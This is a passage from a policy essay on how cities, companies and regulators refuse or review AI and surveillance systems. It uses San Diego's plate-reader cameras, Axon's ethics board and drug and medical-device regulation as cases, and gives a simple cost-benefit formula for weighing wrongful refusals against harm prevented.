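The longest test of these laws is in San Diego. Around 2016 the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors and cameras, which its sustainability department promoted as a way to monitor traffic and parking. According to a San Diego Union-Tribune article reproduced in PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), the police took well over a year to realise that the 3,000 lights contained cameras. In 2018 officers began using the footage to investigate crimes, including a fatal shooting at a restaurant. The footage also helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man.

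Residents objected that nobody had asked them, and in September 2020 the mayor had the cameras switched off until the city had an ordinance, as Cities Today reported. The city passed one in 2022. Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026) lists the steps: the police write a policy and hold public meetings, a Privacy Advisory Board has 90 days to review the proposal, and the council takes the final vote.

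The police then proposed 500 new streetlight cameras with licence plate readers from the company Flock. In 2023 the privacy board advised against them and the council approved them anyway. On 16 November 2026, with two members absent, the council voted 7 to 0 to stop using them. Hindmon and Rusch (2026) report in *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* that several members had changed their position. By the next day nearly every officer had lost access, and the city was arranging for Flock to delete any data that wasn't already evidence.

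This is a real refusal of a working system, and San Diego appears to be the largest American city to have shut down its network of fixed plate readers. But the same objections had been available in 2023, and the advisers had accepted them. The main change by 2026 was political, including fear that federal immigration officers would use the data. An elected body answers to the public, so it may refuse a system only once enough of the public is angry. That is a reasonable way to decide how much surveillance a city wants, but a worse way to protect a small group whose anger nobody notices, such as welfare claimants.

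### An ethics board at a weapons company

A company's own ethics board has less power than San Diego's advisers had. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of outside experts in 2018. The next year the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed.

In 2022 Axon asked the board about a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. The members voted 8 to 4 against it. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop such attacks, which went beyond the trial the board had just rejected. Within days nine members resigned and Smith paused the project.

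The board was competent, and its members' willingness to resign suggests that it was also independent, but it had no authority. Its vote didn't stop the announcement. The publicity around the resignations probably helped bring about the pause, but members can only resign once. A company that wanted its board to matter could promise in advance to publish the board's advice and to wait a fixed time before acting against it.

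In fairness to Smith, he believed the drones would save children, and a panel of academics and former officials has no obvious right to tell a company what to invent. The better conclusion is that a company board should not have the last word on arming drones, whichever way it votes.

### Bans and case-by-case review

An outright ban avoids many of these difficulties. Johnson and colleagues found that a new rule banning a type of algorithm takes far less time and money than persuading a court that an old law forbids it. Nobody has to argue about each vendor's error rates, and companies know what is prohibited before they spend anything. A ban also suits cases where one mistake could be impossible to undo, which is the reason for the proposed ban on superintelligence.

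A ban stops good uses along with bad ones. Whether that matters depends on how many good ones there are and how well reviewers can tell them from the bad. Suppose a hundred departments want some kind of system. Ten of the systems would do 8 units of good each, and the other ninety would do 4 units of harm each. If reviewers approve all the good systems and catch 70% of the bad ones, 27 bad ones get through and do 108 units of harm. That outweighs the 80 units of good, so a ban would be better. If reviewers catch 80%, only 18 get through and do 72 units of harm, so case-by-case review is slightly better.

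If most uses of a technology are harmful, reviewers have to refuse most of what they see, year after year. Experience with the surveillance ordinances suggests that few councils will. If most uses are harmless, a ban blocks many of them to avoid a few mistaken approvals. EU law bans emotion recognition at work, with narrow exceptions. Copycat vendors see this as a lost market, but few employees would miss the technology. Medical diagnosis plainly calls for case-by-case review.

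Bans also have exceptions that someone must monitor. San Francisco forbids its departments to use facial recognition but lets them buy equipment that includes it if they leave that function off, which outsiders will find hard to check. And lawmakers can repeal a ban. Virginia largely barred local police from using facial recognition in 2021 and allowed it again, with conditions, in 2022.

### How refusals come undone

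A project that has been stopped can return to the same body. San Diego's mayor switched off the first cameras until there was an ordinance, so the official problem was the lack of a procedure. Once the city had a procedure, a new system went through it. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme called Safe City and, years later, appointed a new board to oversee it.

A company can also change its name after a refusal. One month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a predictive policing tool, its maker renamed itself Geolitica and replaced the slogan "The Predictive Policing Company" with one about community policing. In 2023 SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors to police, bought some of Geolitica's technology and still maintains versions of the algorithms.

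Work that stops in one place can also continue elsewhere. Palo Alto dropped PredPol while dozens of other American cities kept their contracts. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and later resumed testing in Pittsburgh. An organisation can also have others do what it is barred from doing itself. A lawsuit that Secure Justice filed in 2024 alleges that San Francisco's police had outside agencies run facial recognition searches for them, according to a summary of 48 hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance*.

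Even a refusal that a company accepted may not last. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list, six years after Axon's ethics board advised against the idea.

Some of these returns are proper. Reviewers should look again at a tool they refused for inaccuracy if it is now accurate. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, removed facial analysis from its product after criticism and kept selling the product without it, which is what many of its critics wanted. Making every refusal permanent would penalize people who fix problems, and would probably make reviewers even more reluctant to refuse.

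The first remedy is to publish the reasons for a refusal. Johnson and colleagues found that few owners explained why they had abandoned a system. Without an explanation, the next applicant cannot tell whether the system was dropped because of its error rate, a cheaper alternative or an objection to the whole idea. Published reasons also make it less useful to resubmit a refused system under a new name, particularly if the reviewers describe what the system does to people and leave out the brand.

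The conditions for reapplying should depend on why the project was refused. Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations write down what would have to change before they revisit an abandoned project. If reviewers refused a fraud model because a clearer form would do the job better, the city should have to try the form before it applies again. If they refused because people should not be scored at all, a more accurate model would not address the objection, and only the elected body should be able to reopen the matter.

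One city's refusal cannot bind another, but the city can make its experience hard to ignore. Redden and colleagues want any public body that proposes an automated system to examine how others have used similar ones and say publicly how it will avoid their failures. A public register of refusals would make this easier. Vendors would also have more reason to care about past failures if they had to pay part of the costs. When an Arkansas court ruled against the state's home care algorithm, the state paid three people a $460,000 settlement and the vendor paid nothing.

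Expiry dates should apply to approvals. If San Francisco's law had allowed each old technology to be used for only two years, the police would have had a strong reason to submit those 22 missing policies. A refusal needs no expiry date if the applicant can return with something new, though a short minimum wait would stop a department from resubmitting the same plan until the objectors are tired.

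Finally, both applicants and the people affected need a right of appeal, because reviewers make mistakes and sometimes have grudges. Suppose a panel wrongly refuses ten projects and wrongly approves ten. If only applicants can appeal, and half of those wrongly refused appeal successfully, five wrongful refusals are overturned but all ten wrongful approvals stand. San Francisco lets people sue when a department breaks the surveillance law and fails to correct the violation, but that doesn't help someone who objects that the board should never have approved the technology.

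## What a power to refuse would cost

Reviewers who can refuse harmful AI systems will sometimes refuse useful ones. The useful systems that pass will reach people later, and somebody has to pay for the review. Together these losses could exceed the harm the reviewers prevent, so anyone who proposes a power to refuse should try to estimate both.

### Two kinds of mistake

Take as a baseline a world in which every proposal goes ahead, and suppose that each proposal is either good or harmful. The average gain from adding a review that can refuse is then:

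Gain per proposal = p(1 − b)H − (1 − p)B[a + (1 − a)d] − c

| Symbol | Meaning | Example (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of proposals that are harmful | 0.1 |
| H | Harm that one harmful proposal would do | 50 or 20 |
| B | Benefit of one good proposal | 10 |
| a | Chance that reviewers refuse a good proposal | 0.1 |
| b | Chance that reviewers pass a harmful proposal | 0.4 |
| d | Share of a good proposal's benefit lost to delay | 0.05 |
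| c | Cost of one review, including the applicant's work | 0.5 |

The three parts of the formula are the harm prevented, the benefit lost when reviewers refuse some good proposals and delay the rest, and the cost of the review itself.

With these values, ten of a hundred proposals are harmful and ninety are good. The reviewers stop six of the harmful ones, which prevents 300 units of harm if each would have done 50. They also refuse nine good ones, which loses 90 units of benefit, and delay the other 81, which loses about 40 more. Subtracting another 50 for the reviews themselves leaves a net gain of about 120, or 1.2 per proposal.

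If a harmful proposal would do only 20 units of harm, the same reviewers prevent 120 units of harm but cause about 180 units of loss, a net loss of 0.6 units per proposal. Review breaks even when H is about 30, or three times the benefit of a good system. Reviewers who catch most harmful proposals and wrongly refuse only one good one in ten can therefore leave people worse off. Review is also hard to justify when harmful proposals are rare, since even at H = 50 it produces a net loss if fewer than about 6% of proposals are harmful.

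The formula leaves out the effect of people changing their plans because a review exists. In the case where the review loses 60 per hundred proposals, the loss would shrink to 18 if five of the ten harmful projects were never submitted. If the paperwork also deterred five good projects, the loss would rise back to 58. Reviewers can also improve projects, as American city councils did with many surveillance proposals. If they made ordinary good projects out of two of the four harmful ones they now approve, the review would nearly break even.

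Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so the formula is more useful for finding out what an argument depends on than for settling it. It sets one person's gain against another's injury, omits later inventions that would have built on a refused one, and counts delay only as a loss.

### When waiting is worth something

Delay has some value if people will learn more in the meantime and can't undo a mistake. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for developing wild land that nobody could restore. If people may later learn how valuable the land is, leaving it alone has extra value today because they can still choose to develop or preserve it.

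Suppose a school system could replace its exam markers with software for the next two years. The software is equally likely to do 10 units of good a year or 8 units of harm a year. The markers would find other jobs, so the schools could not switch back. Adopting the software now has an expected gain of 1 unit a year, or 2 in total. If the schools instead wait a year while another country tries it, they can see whether it works and adopt it only if it does. They would then have an even chance of gaining 10 units in the remaining year, for an expected gain of 5.

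Without that information, waiting would be worth only 1, the expected gain from the second year. The information is therefore worth 4, which the OECD calls the quasi-option value, the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. But the OECD points out that the costs of a policy can also be irreversible. A start-up that runs out of money during a review may never reopen, so refusing for now is not always the cautious choice.

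In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster comes, some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none will come, so the best plan is to adopt slowly at first and faster later.

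In their example, the chance of an eventual disaster starts at 20%. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology then cannot stop using it. The damage is between one and five times what a sector produces. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance of one falls to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%. It takes almost 60 years if the new technology improves by 3.8% a year.

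In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly because its misuse does more damage as it improves. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. The result reverses if the damage is small compared with the benefits. They call the model a first attempt and advise caution in interpreting it. The timetable is long partly because they assume that the two technologies start out equally good, so early adopters gain nothing at first. That assumption fits AI poorly in jobs where it already does much better than older tools.

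The model's most criticised assumption is that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harms only through use, and finds that this usually favours faster adoption, especially if they can reverse it.

The exam software shows why. Suppose the schools could switch back, but could learn whether the software worked only by using it. Adopting it now would gain 1 on average in the first year and 5 in the second, when they would keep it only if it had worked. Even if bad software caused harm of 12 a year, so that the first year lost 1 on average, trying it would still gain 4 over the two years. Gans finds that some caution is warranted again when adoption is irreversible, although a limited amount of early use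 can still be best.

Both accounts of learning fit some AI systems. Testers can measure a model's hacking skill before release, but users' attachment to Replika became apparent only after they had started using it. People also learn very little from use unless somebody records the results. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) studied coronary stents, small tubes that hold arteries open, and found practically no sign that European hospitals learned how good a stent was just by implanting it. Nobody was systematically linking the stents to patients' outcomes.

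### Drugs and medical devices

The longest argument over what refusals cost is about American medicines. A 1962 law required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe before they could sell it. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the law saved patients about $100 million a year on useless drugs but cost them $300–400 million in lost drugs and information, and another $50 million in reduced competition. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, the net loss was comparable to a 5–10% tax on all prescriptions.

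In *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Seidman explains how Peltzman reached the smaller figure. If doctors before 1962 had been misled by false claims, they should have prescribed less of a new drug after using it for a few years. Peltzman compared demand just after a drug's launch with demand four years later and found little difference, so he concluded that the law had prevented little waste.

This works only if doctors can tell whether a drug is effective, and they often can't without a large trial. Without one, their mistakes would look like evidence that the drug was good. An estimate of AI's value based on sales would have the same problem, since hospitals bought Epic's disappointing sepsis tool.

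The FDA replied that drug innovation had begun to decline before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had stayed steady. But the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States and found that Americans lacked some useful ones. The FDA later retracted its claim that there was no such gap.

More recently, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated how much evidence reviewers should demand to minimize expected harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. Under the usual standard, an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. For pancreatic cancer, which had no effective treatment, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times more lenient. For prostate cancer, it was stricter than usual, at 1.2% to 1.5%.

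Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) describe the method in an earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* They used data on the burden of each disease to compare the harm from an ineffective drug's side effects with the harm of withholding an effective drug. They then looked for the trial size and pass mark with the least expected harm to patients, both during and after the trial. The 2.5% standard has no such basis, and they trace it partly to quality control in manufacturing.

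In the formula, a stricter pass mark lowers b but raises a, and the best balance depends on H and B. An AI review should therefore require less proof for a tool that addresses a deadly problem with no other solution than for one that saves an office some time. But the drug calculation does not carry over completely, because a cancer patient who takes the risk might also get the cure, while a welfare claimant bears the risk of a faulty fraud score mainly for the city's benefit.

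Delay can be very expensive in an emergency. The economist Casey Mulligan estimated that a half-year delay in approving COVID-19 vaccines cost the United States about a trillion dollars. Few AI systems are that urgent, though a tool that repaired hospital computers during a wave of cyberattacks might be.

Between 2004 and 2013, European bodies checked only that a stent was safe, while the FDA also required proof that it was effective. On average, European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Stents sold in both places reached Europe ten months earlier. But researchers had published a clinical trial for only 20% of the stents available solely in Europe, compared with 85% of those the FDA had approved.

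Grennan and Town compared European hospitals' use of stents that were going through American trials with their use of other stents. Use of the stents in trials rose and became steadier, as one would expect if doctors were learning from the results. They estimated that Europe would have gained most by requiring trials at least 16 or 17 months longer, and that the American rules were about right. In this market, the benefits of extra testing outweighed the delay. Both regions already tested for safety, so the study could not measure the value of safety review itself.

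Lighter review of established products sometimes has better results. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared device types that the FDA had moved to a lower risk class with similar types that were not moved. Moving from the strictest class to the middle one raised patent filings and applications by 140% to 315%, with no significant rise in serious injuries. Moving from the middle class to the lightest cut the price of procedures that used the devices by 32%, and serious injuries fell. Rogers thinks injuries fell partly because manufacturers lost a legal defence and had more reason to fear lawsuits.

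Some of the large percentage increases start from a small baseline. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a discussion of earlier results, Fiedler gives a baseline of half a new device a year for the types leaving the strictest class, which then rose by 2.3. Fiedler also calls the injury data somewhat noisy. All these devices were familiar ones, such as contact lenses and ventilator tubing. Spam filters may be similarly familiar, but companion chatbots are not. Lawsuits are also a weaker substitute for review when the victims never learn that software made the decision.

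### Hospitals, environmental statements and ethics boards

Most American states require a certificate of need before a hospital can add certain services or expensive equipment. Like Norway's old rule for medicines, the requirement makes applicants show that people need the project. Supporters hoped it would stop hospitals from building wasteful capacity and charging patients for it.

In 1998 Christopher Conover and Frank Sloan compared states over time, allowing for other regulations and local conditions. States with long-established certificate-of-need programmes spent about 5% less per person on acute hospital care, but not significantly less on health care overall. They had 2% fewer beds, higher costs per admission and more profitable hospitals. States that dropped their programmes saw no surge in spending. So the laws did little to control costs, but they benefited hospitals that already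 had certificates.

The evidence on quality is mixed. A study of 911,407 Medicare patients who had heart bypass surgery between 1994 and 1999 found that the adjusted odds of death were 22% higher in states without certificate laws. Hospitals in those states each performed fewer of the operations, which could explain the difference, but states with and without such laws also differ in many other ways. In 2009 Vivian Ho and colleagues found that bypass deaths fell in states that repealed their laws, compared with states that kept them, at least for a while.

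These laws are a warning about any AI licence based on need, particularly where existing suppliers can oppose a newcomer's application. The danger is smaller when a city reviews software for its own use, because refusing one fraud model does not give another company a protected market.

Environmental reviews take much longer. The Council on Environmental Quality studied 1,276 impact statements that agencies completed from 2010 to 2018 and found that the process took 4.5 years on average, with a median of 3.5. It later reported a median of a little over two years for statements finished in 2024. The Government Accountability Office reported that the Energy Department typically paid a contractor $1.4 million to prepare an impact statement. The review times don't show how much delay reviews cause, since developers often spend the same years raising money and obtaining other permits.

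Ethics boards are a closer comparison, because many AI reviews would also consist of a committee reading documents. In 2005 Jeremy Sugarman and colleagues reported that running the boards cost a typical American academic medical centre about $740,000 a year. When researchers submitted one observational study to 43 Veterans Affairs sites, one site exempted it, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review and one rejected it as too risky. The process took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months.

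Local conditions might explain some of the disagreement, but surely not all of it. The study posed little danger to anyone, so most of those hours added very little protection. If 43 cities each reviewed the same chatbot, their decisions could easily be just as mixed.

### Products that change in months

A fixed delay takes away a larger share of a product's benefit when the product has a short life. A six-month review would take away about 2.5% of the benefit of a medicine that doctors will prescribe for twenty years, but a third of the benefit of an AI product that a better one will replace after eighteen months. With d at one third and H at 50, the review in the first example loses 1.1 per proposal instead of gaining 1.2.

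*The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026) reports that certifying a medical device in the EU takes a median of 19 to 22 months. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 five months after Fable 5, so a review at that pace would approve models that were already out of date. This is a version of what *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock) calls the "pacing problem", in which technology moves faster than the law.

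The problem is less serious for reviews of uses. A city that scores welfare claimants will probably go on doing so through many versions of the software, and whether it should score them does not depend on the version. Reviewers could decide that question once and then run quick tests on each update. They would need to revisit it if an update changed what the system did to people, for example by using claimants' social media posts to calculate the score.

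### Lobbyists, incumbents and biased reviewers

Companies have reason to lobby over a power to refuse, and large companies can afford more lobbyists. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that selected companies sent back edits while the White House was drafting its unpublished framework for AI models. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. Publishing each draft and everyone's comments would let rivals and critics answer the lobbying, though it would not stop it.

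Even an honest review favours companies that have been through one before. Rogers found that easing device rules helped smaller and less experienced firms most. In a survey Rogers cites, mostly young companies put the average cost of the middle route to approval at $24 million and of the strictest route at $75 million. They had some reason to remember the costs as higher than they were, but a start-up would need outside investors to pay even half of either sum. The first company to seek approval for a new kind of device also waits about 34% longer than the second, according to research cited in *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, partly because regulators have not yet written any guidance.

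Reviewers can reduce this advantage, but not eliminate it, by publishing their tests and past decisions and by charging small firms less. A legislature that cares about competition might accept what remains of it for systems that decide who gets housing, but not for systems that recommend films.

Individual reviewers also have too much influence in some agencies. Seidman reports that, according to FDA staff, one official distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. Published reasons and a right of appeal would make such a long blockage less likely, whether politics or temperament caused it.

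Political pressure can push a whole agency toward refusal. An FDA commissioner complained that Congress had held countless hearings about drugs the agency had approved, but not one about its failure to approve a drug. Patients harmed by a bad drug can testify, while those whom an unapproved drug would have helped usually don't know it. American cities reviewing police technology seem to face the opposite pressure, since their own police want the equipment and councils have almost never refused it. A second panel could help with both problems if it checked a sample of refusals as well as approvals.

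Companies may also take their work abroad. Azamatov and colleagues cite survey evidence that medical device manufacturers have moved first approvals and launches away from the EU. Manufacturers benefit from making the threat to leave sound serious, but long certification times make it believable. AI developers could move more easily, because they can serve customers in one country from computers in another.

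A review that applies wherever people use a system avoids part of this problem. A welfare office in Amsterdam cannot move to Singapore, and a vendor gains nothing by moving there if the office still needs approval to buy its product. The country may still lose research jobs and some influence over how companies build AI. If a danger crosses borders, as with a model that helps with cyberattacks, a country may gain very little protection by refusing the system on its own.

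Even with perfect reviewers, the objection remains that refusal imposes some people's values on others. Wardell and his colleague Louis Lasagna thought that doctors should usually weigh a drug's risks for each patient, because banning a drug that harms most people also takes it from the few it would help. Similarly, someone who enjoys a companion chatbot may resent a regulator who considers it a poor substitute for friends.

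Approving everything also limits some people's freedom, since a claimant has to live with a scoring system that other people chose. The case for a power to refuse is therefore strongest for systems that people can't avoid. For products that adults choose for themselves and that mostly affect only them, the same argument supports warnings and safety rules, but not a test of whether the product is worth having. Many products, such as smart glasses that film passers-by, fall between these two groups.

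### Cheaper ways to refuse

The most effective way to reduce the losses from review is to give fewer proposals a full review. In the example of a hundred proposals with H at 20, reviewing all of them loses 60. If a short form identifies 40 that deserve a full review, including nine of the ten harmful ones, the reviewers stop just over five of the nine harmful ones and no longer delay most of the good projects. The review then gains about 43, minus the burden of the forms. Environmental agencies already work roughly this way. By one official estimate, about 95% of NEPA reviews rely on standard exclusions and fewer than 1% require a full impact statement.

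However, a threshold based on the wrong measure can miss systems that need review. A price threshold misses free software, and a computing-power threshold misses a small model that decides who loses benefits. It makes more sense to base the threshold on how much the system can do to a person and whether that person can refuse it.

Deadlines limit the delay. From 25 February 2027, an EU regulation will set maximum times for each stage of certifying a medical device and require the certifying bodies to publish how long they take and what they charge. The drafter also has to say what happens when reviewers miss a deadline. Before 1962, an American company could sell a new drug unless the FDA rejected it within sixty days. Frances Kelsey, an FDA officer, kept the sedative thalidomide off the market by repeatedly asking for more evidence, which restarted the sixty days. The drug caused severe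 deformities in thousands of babies abroad. Automatic approval is reasonable for a scheduling tool but reckless for anything as dangerous as thalidomide. In those cases, a missed deadline should bring in more reviewers.

Making a single decision about a class of systems takes less work than reviewing each project separately. Since 2020, federal rules have required most American studies at several sites to use one ethics board, which should prevent another case of 43 boards reading the same plan. But one wrong decision then affects every site. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a similar approach for whole sectors, called a regulatory sandbox. Sectors where the technology could do little damage may adopt it freely, and the others have to wait until a set date. In their model, some version of the sandbox always does better than leaving the choice to firms that bear only part of the damage, though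 regulators need to know roughly which sectors are dangerous.

Provisional approval lets people use a system while reviewers collect evidence. Grennan and Town estimate that if monitoring after a stent's launch were as informative as a trial and cost nothing extra, the benefit to society would rise by 15–18%. They describe that as an extreme case, but weaker monitoring would still help. For AI, the approval should require the organisation to record outcomes, including for people the system passes over, and should expire if the organisation fails to do so. Provisional approval suits only a system that can be switched off, so the organisation should keep enough staff to take the work back.
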